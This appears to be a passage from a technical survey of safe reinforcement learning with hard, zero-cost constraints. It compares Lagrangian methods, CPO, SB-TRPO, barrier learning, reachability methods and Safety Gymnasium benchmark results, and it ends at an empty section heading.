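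Many proofs use Slater's condition. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) assumes it to prove strong duality, meaning that the smallest value of D(λ) equals the best return within the constraint. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) states strong duality under the same assumption. Strong duality in a finite problem doesn't need the condition, because the duality theorem for linear programs requires only a feasible policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality without the condition for a class of problems that maximise the average reward per step. It uses the condition only to bound the multiplier, as does *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026).

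That limit follows from strong duality in one step. Let V* be the best return within the constraint, and let π̄ be a policy with margin ζ. No policy's Lagrangian exceeds V* at the optimal price, so J_r(π̄) + λ*ζ ≤ V*, which gives

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V^*-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}.$$

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) states that λ* is at most 1/ζ if all returns lie between 0 and 1. Returns in the detour example lie between 0 and 10, so the limit is 10/ζ, which is 200 at ε = 0.05 and 10,000 at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0 there is no limit. The smallest multiplier that solves the dual problem is 40 in all three cases.

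So the guarantee fails at a threshold of zero, even though a finite multiplier still exists. In practice, a designer no longer knows what upper limit to set on λ. The algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues, for instance, keeps λ between 0 and an upper limit U, which must be above λ*. When policies must stay within the threshold, U is proportional to 1/ζ.

### How many samples a small threshold needs

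Vaswani and colleagues ask how much data an agent needs if it doesn't know the transition probabilities but can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may exceed the threshold by a small error α. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the threshold at all. In both cases its reward must be within α of the best. With S states and A actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

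| Goal | Expected cost of the final policy | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed feasibility | at most ε + α | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^3\alpha^2\big)$ |
| Strict feasibility | at most ε | $SA/\big((1-\gamma)^5\alpha^2\zeta^2\big)$ |

The relaxed goal takes no more data than a problem without constraints. The strict goal takes more, and the amount grows as 1/ζ², so halving the margin ζ quadruples it. Vaswani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

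The factor of 1/ζ² comes from the safety margin the algorithm subtracts from the threshold. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated problem with a slightly lower threshold, ε − Δ. If its cost estimates are off by less than Δ, the policy's true cost is within ε. Lowering the threshold by Δ reduces the reward by roughly λ*Δ. Since λ* can be as large as about 1/((1−γ)ζ), Δ must be about α(1−γ)ζ to keep that loss below α. Halving the estimation error takes four times as many samples, so the required number grows with 1/Δ² and hence with 1/ζ². At ε = 0 the method can't be used, because no policy meets a negative threshold.

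Later work finds the same dependence in other settings. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study an agent that learns from complete episodes of H steps instead of a simulator. Their algorithm needs about SAH³/α² episodes for the relaxed goal and SAH⁵/(α²ζ²) for the strict one. Leaving out constants and logarithms again, the strict goal takes H²/ζ² times as many. With 100 steps per episode, that is at least 400 times as many for a threshold of 5 and four million times as many for a threshold of 0.05. Their theory requires a threshold above zero. The strict-feasibility bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also has ζ² in its denominator.

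Better mathematics can't entirely remove the difficulty at zero. Suppose an agent knows that the detour is safe but doesn't know whether the shortcut never leads to a collision or does so once in a million trips. The agent must take the shortcut to get close to the best reward if it is safe, but a hard constraint forbids it if there is any chance of a collision. No number of collision-free test trips can show that the shortcut is safe, because the collision probability could be too small for those trips to detect. The agent needs other knowledge, such as which states can follow each action, and Shi and colleagues assume it has this.

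The sample bound for the relaxed goal doesn't contain ζ, because the algorithm creates its own margin by loosening the threshold by a fraction of α. If the threshold is zero, the resulting policy may have an expected cost of up to α, so the constraint is soft rather than hard.

### What "zero violation" means

Several papers give guarantees of "zero constraint violation" during learning. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines this to mean that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every training episode has an expected cost of at most ε. This is weaker than a hard constraint because the threshold ε must be positive. In the detour example with ε = 0.05, an algorithm could meet this definition while 5% of its episodes ended in a collision.

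The guarantee is still valuable because it covers all of training, not only the final policy. It requires the agent to start with a strictly feasible policy, whose expected cost c₀ is below ε. The algorithm adds to its cost estimates a safety allowance that is large for rarely tried actions and shrinks with experience. It repeats the initial policy until that policy's estimated cost, including the allowance, falls below the midpoint between c₀ and ε. From then on, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose estimated cost, including the allowance, is at most ε.

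The price is regret, the total reward that the agent loses during training compared with using the best policy from the start. Over K episodes, and leaving out logarithms and terms that don't grow with K, the regret is at most about

$$\frac{H^3}{\varepsilon-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

Because this bound grows with the square root of K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. But the bound also has the margin ε − c₀ in its denominator. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduce the safety allowance and lower the bound to H^2.5·√(S²AK)/(ε − c₀). With 100 states and 100 steps per episode, the new bound is 100 times smaller, but it has the same denominator. They note that the threshold must be positive because they assume a known strictly feasible policy.

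At ε = 0, the best possible starting policy has c₀ = 0, so the midpoint between c₀ and ε is also 0. The estimated cost includes an added allowance, so it never falls below this midpoint. The algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues would therefore repeat its starting policy forever, without violating the constraint or making progress.

The guarantee is weaker if the algorithm knows only the cost c₀ of some strictly feasible policy, and not the policy itself. Policies may then exceed the threshold during training, but the total excess stays below a bound that doesn't depend on K. The algorithm achieves this by adding a term to the cost when it updates λ, which makes λ rise faster early in training. The term then fades.

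### Whether cheap episodes cancel expensive ones

The word "total" needs care here, because there are two ways to add up the excess cost of the policies π₁ to π_K used in training:

$$\max\Big\{0,\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-\varepsilon\big)\Big\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big\{0,\;J_c(\pi_k)-\varepsilon\big\}.$$

An episode below the threshold cancels one above it in the left-hand sum but not in the right-hand sum. The Lagrangian method in the detour example ended up alternating between the shortcut, with an excess of 0.05, and the detour, with an excess of −0.05. Over 1,000 such episodes, the left-hand sum is 0 and the right-hand sum is 25. Yu and colleagues point out that this cancellation lets an algorithm switch between safe and unsafe policies and still have a total of zero.

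The total violation that Liu, Zhou and colleagues bound lets episodes below the threshold offset episodes above it, as does the measure that Liu, Li and Yang use for the training episodes. This is reasonable if the operator will deploy a random mixture of all the policies, because the mixture's expected cost is the average of their expected costs. But neither measure is much of a guide to the safety of any single training episode.

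Yu and colleagues credit Efroni and others with the sum in which negative excesses don't cancel positive ones. The field calls it "hard constraint violation", which is yet another use of "hard". This sum can be zero even if every policy causes accidents, provided that each policy's expected cost stays within ε. When the threshold is zero, no episode has a negative excess, so the sums with and without cancellation both equal the total expected cost of training.

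### Constrained Policy Optimization gets stuck

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, computes its multiplier from scratch at every update instead of accumulating one. In the idealised version that Wagner and colleagues describe, each update at a zero threshold maximises reward over the zero-cost policies in a trust region around the current policy π_k. The trust region contains every policy for which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much its action probabilities differ from those of π_k, is at most δ. If no policy in the trust region has zero cost, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces the cost as far as the trust region allows.

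Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show how recovery steps can ruin the reward. An agent starts in s₀. Action a takes it to s₁, where it earns a reward, while action b keeps it away from s₁. In s₁, action a incurs a cost and action b is safe. The best policy chooses a in s₀ and b in s₁, which has zero cost and a discounted reward of γ.

Suppose the agent starts by choosing each action with probability 0.5 in both states. The KL divergence becomes infinite if an update removes an action that the current policy sometimes takes, so no update can remove one. The probability of choosing a twice in a row therefore stays above zero, and so does the cost, which makes every update a recovery step. No recovery step makes the agent go to s₁ more often, because that would raise the cost and use up part of the permitted change. The agent's reward can therefore never exceed 0.5γ, half of what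 is possible, even though the best policy has zero cost.

With a positive threshold, the recovery steps would eventually bring the cost below ε. CPO would then go back to maximising reward, and could visit s₁ more often while learning to choose b there. With a threshold of zero, CPO never goes back to maximising reward.

### SB-TRPO asks for only part of the possible cost reduction

Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO), the algorithm that Wagner and colleagues propose instead, has no recovery phase. Let c_k* be the lowest expected cost within the trust region around the current policy π_k. The idealised update is

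$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi}\quad&J_r(\pi)\\ \text{subject to}\quad&J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_k)-\beta\,\big(J_c(\pi_k)-c_k^*\big),\\ &\text{KL divergence from }\pi_k\text{ to }\pi\text{ at most }\delta.\end{aligned}$$

The safety bias β is a number above 0 and at most 1. If the current cost is 0.20 and the lowest cost within reach is 0.12, the new policy's cost must be at most 0.14 when β = 0.75. Among the policies that meet this limit, the update picks the one with the highest reward. Unlike a fixed positive threshold, this limit changes with the current policy.

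With β = 1, each update must reduce cost as much as possible, and the algorithm behaves like CPO. With a smaller β, the update can reduce cost by less. In the two-state example, this lets the agent make action a less likely in s₁ without also avoiding s₁.

The convergence theorem assumes a finite problem and an algorithm that solves each update exactly, but it holds for any starting policy. For every permitted β, the expected cost converges to the lowest possible value, which is zero if a zero-cost policy exists. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best reward among policies with that cost.

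The proof of the reward part shows why β must be below 1. Suppose training settled near a policy with the lowest cost but a poor reward. A mixture could then give a share β to a nearby policy that also has the lowest cost but a better reward, and a share 1 − β to the current policy. Reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, so the mixture moves the cost a fraction β of the way to its minimum, which is enough to satisfy the update. The mixture also has a better reward, so training could not have settled there. With β = 1, the mixture would contain nothing of the current policy and could lack an action that the current policy still takes, which would make the KL divergence infinite.

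The same property of the KL divergence limits the theorem's guarantee. If the first policy gives every action some probability, so does every later one. If one of those actions leads to a violation, the expected cost approaches zero but stays positive after any finite number of updates. A designer could remove the remaining risk by deploying a policy that takes only the most likely action in each state, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

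The practical version trains a neural network and approximates the update. It computes one step that improves reward as much as possible and another that reduces cost as much as possible, then combines them, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve the required reduction. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 0.1 and the cost step would lower it by 0.2. With β = 0.75, the required reduction is 0.15, so the cost step gets five-sixths of the weight.

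A second theorem shows that, for this version, a small enough step in the combined direction lowers the cost if the cost gradient isn't zero. If β is below 1 and the cost step doesn't work against the reward, a small enough step doesn't lower the reward either. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but the algorithm estimates them from a batch of episodes. In the experiments, each batch has 20 episodes of 1,000 time steps. When only one episode in 100 contains a violation, 82% of batches contain none. The estimated cost gradient is then zero, and the update is based on reward alone, even if that makes violations more likely.

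Wagner and colleagues found that none of the methods they tested, including their own SB-TRPO, came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They list sparse cost signals and noisy gradients among the likely reasons, and recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate during deployment.

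## How can an agent learn to avoid every violation?

Under a hard constraint, the agent may take an action only if it can still keep its cost at zero afterwards. If the designer knows which states can follow each action, the repeated deletion described earlier removes every action that fails this condition and leaves an ordinary Markov decision process to solve.

### A harmless state that leads to a violation

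Suppose a robot has to cross this grid:

| Start | B | C | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| wall | D | E | hazard |

The top row is level, and the bottom row is an icy slope that runs from D down to the hazard. A parcel lies in D. From B, the robot can drive on to C or go down to D. From D, it can only try to climb back to B, which works nine times in ten. Otherwise it slides into E, and from there it can only slide into the hazard, at a cost of 1.

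Deletion rules out D and E, even though being in either state has zero cost. The slide out of E has a positive cost, so the designer deletes it first. The climb out of D might end in E, which now has no actions left, so the designer deletes the climb next, and then the move from B to D. The robot can still reach the goal along the top row, but it has to leave the parcel behind. The designer would delete the same actions even if the robot slid only once in a million climbs. With ε = 0.05, the robot could fetch the parcel in half of its episodes.

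*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses two terms for this distinction. The safe set contains the states with no violation, and a policy's feasible set contains the states from which the policy never reaches a violation. D and E are in the safe set but not in any policy's feasible set.

### Learning a barrier from damage

An agent that doesn't know the environment can learn from experience to make the same deletion. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) proposed giving the agent a damage signal D alongside the reward, with D = 1 after a violation and D = 0 otherwise. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) then proved how quickly such an agent can find every unsafe action.

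Their method converts damage into log(1 − D), which is 0 after a safe step and −∞ after a violation. The barrier function B*(s,a) is the highest expected sum of these terms that the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

$$B^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1-D)+\max_{a'}B^*(s',a')\Big].$$

An average that includes −∞ with any positive probability is −∞. The equation is therefore equivalent to the deletion rule. B* is −∞ if the action might cause damage immediately or lead to a state where every action is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

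The agent starts with B = 0 everywhere. After each observed step, it adds log(1 − D) and the highest barrier value in the next state to its entry for that state and action. The entry for a safe pair stays at 0, and one bad outcome permanently marks a pair as unsafe. On the grid, the first slide into the hazard marks the action in E. A later slide from D to E marks the climb, and a later move from B to D marks that move.

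These updates don't use the reward, so the agent can learn the barrier separately and reuse it when the task changes. To choose actions, it adds the barrier to the ordinary reward value, which gives every unsafe action a value of −∞.

With S states and A actions, the expected number of samples T until the agent has found every unsafe pair satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[T]\le(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\log(SA+1).$$

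The lag L is the longest the agent may have to wait for the damage from an unsafe action to become apparent, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. With 100 states, 4 actions, a lag of 5 and ρ = 0.1, the sample bound is about 144,000. With ρ = 0.001, it is 14.4 million. Unlike the usual bounds for learning a nearly optimal policy, this one doesn't depend on a desired accuracy or a discount factor, because the agent only has to observe that a bad outcome is possible, not estimate how often it occurs.

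The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that can sample any state-action pair at any time. The bound ρ excludes arbitrarily rare collisions, which no number of test trips could rule out. An agent that isn't given ρ still finds every unsafe pair eventually, but it can't determine when it has found them all.

Castellano and colleagues accept that an agent without a model cannot avoid violations during training. They guarantee that the expected number of times the agent tries an unsafe state-action pair is finite, with the same bound as T.

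They also tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle, dividing positions, headings and actions into a finite grid. After learning the barrier, the robot learned to reach a goal and succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage they examined. A standard learner succeeded in 49 of 100 runs after both 20,000 and 50,000 episodes. This comparison doesn't count the two million episodes that the first robot had already used to learn the barrier.

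### Tolerated damage takes more evidence

Castellano and colleagues also analyse a simpler problem in which an agent chooses among machines, each with its own unknown probability of causing damage. An agent that tolerates no damage discards a machine the first time the machine causes any. A machine with a 10% damage rate lasts ten tries on average, and the agent never discards a safe machine.

If the agent tolerates damage rates up to 10%, one damaging outcome isn't enough to reject a machine, so the agent runs a statistical test that compares a rate of 10% with a lower one, such as 5%. Each damaging outcome counts against the machine and each harmless one counts for it. If the agent accepts a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a good machine, the paper's bound on the expected number of tries needed to reject a bad one is 146. If the lower rate is 9% instead of 5%, the bound rises to about 5,070.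 The test guarantees nothing about machines with rates between the lower rate and 10%.

A zero limit is therefore easier to learn here than a positive one, whereas with Lagrangian methods it is harder. This advantage depends on damage being reasonably frequent, because it takes about 10,000 tries to identify a machine that causes damage once in 10,000 tries.

### Tracking the worst future violation

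A damage signal gives no warning before the first violation. Reachability methods, which come from control theory, use a graded measure h(s) that is positive during a violation and negative when the agent is safe with some margin. For a drone that must stay at least 0.5 metres above the ground, h could be 0.5 minus its height in metres.

The value of a policy is then the largest h that it ever reaches, instead of a sum. If this worst value is at most zero, no violation occurs. The value of an action is the larger of the current h and the worst value that follows if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterward.

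This rule has too many solutions to learn from directly. Suppose a robot stands still where h = −1. Its value should be −1, but the rule only requires V = max{−1, V}, which is also true of V = 5. *Safe Score Matching* credits Fisac and others (2019) with a discounted version:

$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma_h)\,h(s)+\gamma_h\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

For the stationary robot, −1 is now the only solution. In general, repeated updates converge to a single solution, which approaches the true worst value as γ_h approaches 1.

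Discounting can, however, hide a distant violation. Suppose h is −1 until an unavoidable crash, after which it stays at 1. The discounted value T steps before the crash is 2γ_h^T − 1. With γ_h = 0.99, this is negative when the crash is 69 or more steps away, so the state looks safe even though the crash is unavoidable. With γ_h = 0.999, this happens at 693 or more steps. A discounted sum of nonnegative costs doesn't have this problem, because safe steps can't cancel a violation.

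### RESPO estimates the chance of any violation

Averaging causes another problem when the environment is random. An action that leads to a worst value of −1 nine times in ten, and of 1 otherwise, has an average of −0.8 and looks safe. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), an algorithm that instead learns the probability φ(s) of ever reaching a violation from state s. At a violation, φ is 1, and elsewhere it is the average of φ over the next states. On the grid, the safest policy has φ = 0 in B, 0.1 in D and 1 in E.

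RESPO uses this probability to weight two objectives. Where φ = 0, it maximises reward subject to zero expected cost. Where φ = 1, it ignores reward and minimises the discounted sum of costs. In D, the first objective would have a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1.

The paper argues for minimising a sum of costs rather than the worst value, because many improvements leave the worst value unchanged. If a trajectory contains one violation of size 3 and a hundred of size 2, removing the hundred smaller ones leaves its worst value at 3. Minimising the worst value also doesn't guarantee that the agent returns to the feasible set when it could.

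RESPO has to learn φ more slowly than the policy but faster than the Lagrange multiplier. If φ changes too fast, it measures the risk of the current policy instead of the safest one. If it changes too slowly, the multiplier may grow very large before φ adjusts. Either mistake lowered the reward in the paper's tests.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, RESPO had no violations and the highest reward of the constrained methods. In PointButton, where a robot must press buttons while avoiding obstacles, RCRL, an earlier worst-value method, earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. A standard Lagrangian method with a threshold of 0 had few violations but earned almost no reward, as one might expect if its multiplier could only rise.

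### Safe Score Matching keeps separate safe routes

If an obstacle lies straight ahead, passing it on the left or right may be safe, while anything in between is not. Many learning algorithms choose actions from a bell curve, which has a single peak and can put too much probability on the unsafe middle. *Safe Score Matching* uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps and can give both safe routes high probability.

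The algorithm uses a learned estimate of Q_h to guide the refinement. In each state, it evaluates a sampled action and several nearby alternatives. If the lowest value is at most zero, it treats the state as feasible and steers actions that appear safe towards higher reward. Otherwise, it steers actions to reduce the worst violation. The theory assumes deterministic dynamics.

The authors tested it on two tasks with speed limits, counting the steps over the limit in episodes of 1,000 steps. CAL and ALGD are Lagrangian methods with a cost threshold of 25. RAC, which implements RCRL, and RESPO use reachability. The table gives averages over five training runs:

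| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah cost | Swimmer reward | Swimmer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |

RESPO trained for ten million steps and the others for one million. RAC's high HalfCheetah cost comes from two runs in which its multiplier fell to about zero and the policy broke the limit at almost every step. CAL and ALGD were allowed a cost of up to 25, so only their costs above 25 count as failures.

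In CarGoal1, a navigation task, 93.5% of the method's episodes had no violations, and the average cost was 1.00, so the remaining 6.5% must have averaged about 15 violations each.

The method also did well at controlling a simulated three-dimensional quadrotor and an F-16 aircraft. On a two-dimensional quadrotor it had the lowest tracking error, but it predicted the fewest starting states to be safe, and RESPO's safety predictions were more reliable. Searching over more candidate actions per state can reduce violations. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, 2.2% of 500 test episodes contained a violation with eight candidates and none did with 32, although the final tracking error rose from 0.32 to 0.45. Zero violations in 500 episodes is still consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

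### The joint Bellman operator caps reward by safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and safety in one value instead of switching between them. Their safety margin g has the opposite sign to h, so a positive g is safe. The full method also includes an adversary that disturbs the agent. Without it, the joint value is

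$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\min\{r(s,a),g(s)\}+\gamma\min\Big\{r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big],\ Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)\Big\}.$$

Here Q_safe is the discounted worst-case safety value of the current policy. If neither minimum takes effect, the formula reduces to the standard equation for reward. If an action leads to a violation, Q_safe is negative and caps the joint value, no matter how much reward the action would earn. Rewards are never negative, so a safe action has a joint value of at least zero and the agent prefers it.

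The cap mustn't reduce the value of safe actions, so the method multiplies g by a large constant K. The theory requires K to be at least

$$\frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta},$$

where R_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the smallest safety value that any safe policy has within the feasible set. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.1, K must be at least 1,010. As with Slater's condition, a shrinking safety margin sends the bound to infinity. Large values of K can also make training numerically unstable, so in practice the user has to tune it.

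For finite problems, Rao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best reward a safe policy can earn, if learning gets close enough to a safe solution. The algorithm updates Q_safe quickly and Q slowly, because a small change in Q can switch the policy abruptly. The proof also assumes that every action that might leave the feasible set has a clearly negative safety value. That assumption can fail when the chance of leaving is small, because Q_safe averages over next states.

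JointSAC, the neural-network version, had an average cost of at most 0.03 on all 11 simulated movement tasks. Each average covers 1,500 test episodes, 300 from each of five training runs. One baseline was a safety filter, which overrides a task policy when it is about to become unsafe. The others were three constrained learning algorithms with a threshold of 0. These are the results for three of the tasks:

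| Method | Hopper reward | Hopper cost | HalfCheetah velocity (v0) reward | HalfCheetah velocity (v0) cost | Walker2d velocity (v1) reward | Walker2d velocity (v1) cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JointSAC | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,783 | 0.00 | 2,057 | 0.02 |
| Safety filter | 1,170 | 0.00 | 986 | 0.01 | 576 | 0.21 |
| PCPO | 1,374 | 0.00 | 453 | 0.01 | 829 | 0.11 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,074 | 0.97 | 2,214 | 152.87 | 1,178 | 1.52 |
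| SAC-Lagrangian | 755 | 0.40 | 2,256 | 0.15 | 433 | 0.60 |

JointSAC earned more reward than the safety filter on ten of the 11 tasks, but the filter was safer on Hopper. JointSAC's mean cost there was 152.87 with a standard deviation of 341, which one run with a cost of about 764 and four runs near zero would produce. JointSAC's cost rounds to 0.00 on seven tasks, but that could still include up to seven violations in 1,500 episodes.

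### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The same methods can enforce a positive budget in every episode if the agent tracks how much of the budget remains. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, add the remaining budget to the state. Each violation reduces it by one, and a new damage signal equals 1 only when the budget falls below zero. Avoiding that signal is a zero-threshold problem, so barrier learning applies without change.

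To avoid learning a separate barrier for every budget, Castellano and colleagues compute the smallest budget k*(s,a) with which the agent can take an action and be certain not to overspend:

$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\text{damage possible})+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

The maximum covers every next state that can occur, however unlikely. If the episode ends at the hazard, going down to D on the grid requires a budget of 1, so a robot may fetch the parcel with that budget but not with a budget of 0. The computation has to start with every entry at zero, because adding the same number to every entry of a solution gives another solution.

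Sauté RL, proposed by Sootla and others in 2022, also adds the accumulated cost to the state. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) write in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* that it sets the reward to −∞ once this cost exceeds the budget. In their example, one route has a reward of 8 and a cost of 5, and another has a reward of 3 and a cost of 3. With a budget of 4, Sauté RL always takes the second route, for a reward of 3. Jiang and colleagues consider this too conservative, but their objection applies only if the designer wanted to limit the average cost. An average limit of 4 would let the agent take each route half of the time, for a mean reward of 5.5.

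Jiang and colleagues replace −∞ with a finite penalty λ per unit of cost, applied only in episodes that exceed the budget. In the example, any λ above 1 makes the lower-cost route better. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty has to exceed 2.5, because it also penalizes that route's 3 units of cost. As λ goes to infinity, their method becomes a strict cost limit on every episode.

### Why neural networks stop short of zero

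The guarantees for barriers and for the joint Bellman operator cover finite problems, in which the agent can store a separate value for each state-action pair. Once a pair is marked −∞, learning about other pairs doesn't change its value. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so an update for one state also shifts its estimates for others. A small shift can make a slightly unsafe action look safe. Rao and colleagues say JointSAC loses the strict guarantee because of this approximation.

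One such mistake can take the agent outside the feasible set, and from there a violation may be unavoidable. If the agent makes a mistake in one decision out of 100,000, about 1% of its 1,000-step episodes will contain a mistake.

A safety margin can compensate for errors of a known size. *Safe Score Matching* proves that if the estimate of Q_h is never off by more than e, accepting only actions with an estimate of −e or lower excludes every unsafe action. But the paper doesn't establish a value for e, and its experiments use no margin. It calls learning accurate safety values an open problem when the data keep changing with the policy.

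All these methods need information about where violations occur. Barrier learning gets this information by causing damage. Reachability methods need a measure of how close each state is to a violation, and Rao and colleagues warn that such a measure is often hard to specify outside a simulator.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* keeps a strict safety guarantee with neural networks by using a known, deterministic model. The designer first certifies a small region, for example around a hovering position, in which a simple controller always keeps the agent safe. A neural network then learns a backup policy that steers the agent back to this region. Before each action, the method simulates the backup policy in the model and, if necessary, adjusts the action so that a safe return remains possible. The backup network needs no certificate of its own because the method checks its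 behavior in simulation.

In the paper's tests, this approach was safe in 100% of cases, both when keeping a simulated vehicle in its lane and when flying a quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state through a loop. The guarantee covers only the modelled dynamics, so a gust of wind left out of the model could still cause a crash.

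## What do experiments show at zero and at positive thresholds?

In simulations, agents with a threshold of zero have learned to avoid nearly every violation when the rule is a speed limit, but not when they must steer around obstacles. A positive threshold sometimes lets agents earn more reward. But many agents exceed even a generous threshold on the obstacle tasks, so some of their violations come from imperfect learning rather than from what the threshold allows.

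### The Safety Gymnasium benchmark

Many of these tests use Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released the original version, Safety Gym, in November 2019. Ji, Zhang and colleagues extended it in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

In the navigation tasks, a robot with simulated lidar has to reach a goal, press buttons, push a box to a target or drive in circles without leaving a marked area. A name such as PointGoal2 gives the robot (Point, which can turn on the spot, or Car, which has to steer), the task and the difficulty level. Ray and colleagues randomised the layout in every episode to stop agents from memorising a route. In the velocity tasks, a simulated animal or walking machine earns reward for moving forward but has to stay below a speed limit.

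As Tetteh and Fleming describe the benchmark, a step above the speed limit has a cost of 1. In navigation, each kind of violation adds 1 to a step's cost, so a step with two kinds has a cost of 2. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the customary limit on its expected total cost is 25. Costs are counted per time step of violation, not per accident, so a robot that takes 20 steps to cross a hazard incurs a cost of 20 and can do so in every episode without exceeding the limit.

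The threshold of 25 is a convention. Ray and colleagues, who created the original benchmark, call a threshold a hyperparameter that a human selects. The hazards are simulated, so there are no accident records to derive a better number from.

### Ten algorithms with a threshold of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO, their method that requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update, with ten existing algorithms whose cost thresholds they set to 0. They used seven tasks, with the navigation tasks at the hardest level. They trained each algorithm on each task with five random seeds, for 20 million steps per run.

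They report two measures designed for hard constraints. Safety probability is the share of episodes without any violation. Safe reward is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives both for four of the algorithms:

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 60%, 72 | 58%, 510 |
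| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 33%, 1.3 | 57%, 18 |
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 81%, 11 | 86%, 7.5 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 78%, −0.49 | 59%, −0.29 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 89%, −0.19 | 65%, −0.13 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 79%, 0.09 | 47%, 1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 75%, 0.23 | 45%, 1.2 |

On the two velocity tasks and Car Circle, SB-TRPO avoided violations in at least 98% of episodes and still did the task. On Point Goal, it avoided violations in only 68% of episodes. CPO, which can get stuck reducing cost, avoided them in 86% of episodes there, but its reward was negative. In this benchmark, an agent can lose reward by moving away from its goal, and videos of the similar Car Goal task show CPO's robot staying away from the task area.

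The direction of the policy updates supports the explanation that CPO gets stuck. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the direction that would raise reward fastest. An angle below 90° means the update should improve reward. On Car Circle, SB-TRPO's angles were mostly between 60° and 70°, while CPO's were mostly around 90° or more.

The imperfect safety on Point Goal is probably a failure of learning, because a robot that starts clear of the hazards could avoid every violation by standing still. In this task, the agent also incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard, so it learns nothing from a near miss. On the velocity tasks, by contrast, the cost depends directly on the agent's speed.

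SB-TRPO's mean cost on Point Goal was 18, which would have met the customary soft limit of 25. However, 68% of its episodes had zero cost, so the other 32% violated a hard limit of zero and must have averaged about 56.

The comparison is less exact than it looks in the table. Wagner and colleagues searched over values of SB-TRPO's safety bias before fixing it at 0.75, but they ran the baselines with a software library's default settings, apart from the threshold. Results also varied widely between seeds. TRPO-Lagrangian's safety probability on Hopper Velocity was 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, roughly what three perfectly safe runs and two completely unsafe ones would produce.

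An implementation detail affected the results as much as the choice of algorithm did. SB-TRPO normally judges actions by the totals that followed them. When Wagner and colleagues used a neural network to predict those totals instead, with the same safety bias, safety on Point Goal fell from 68% to 51% and safe reward rose from 1.6 to 5.0. Raising the safety bias to 0.8 returned both to about their original values. The cost threshold was zero throughout, so these differences come entirely from the learning method.

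### Earlier work on zero-cost policies

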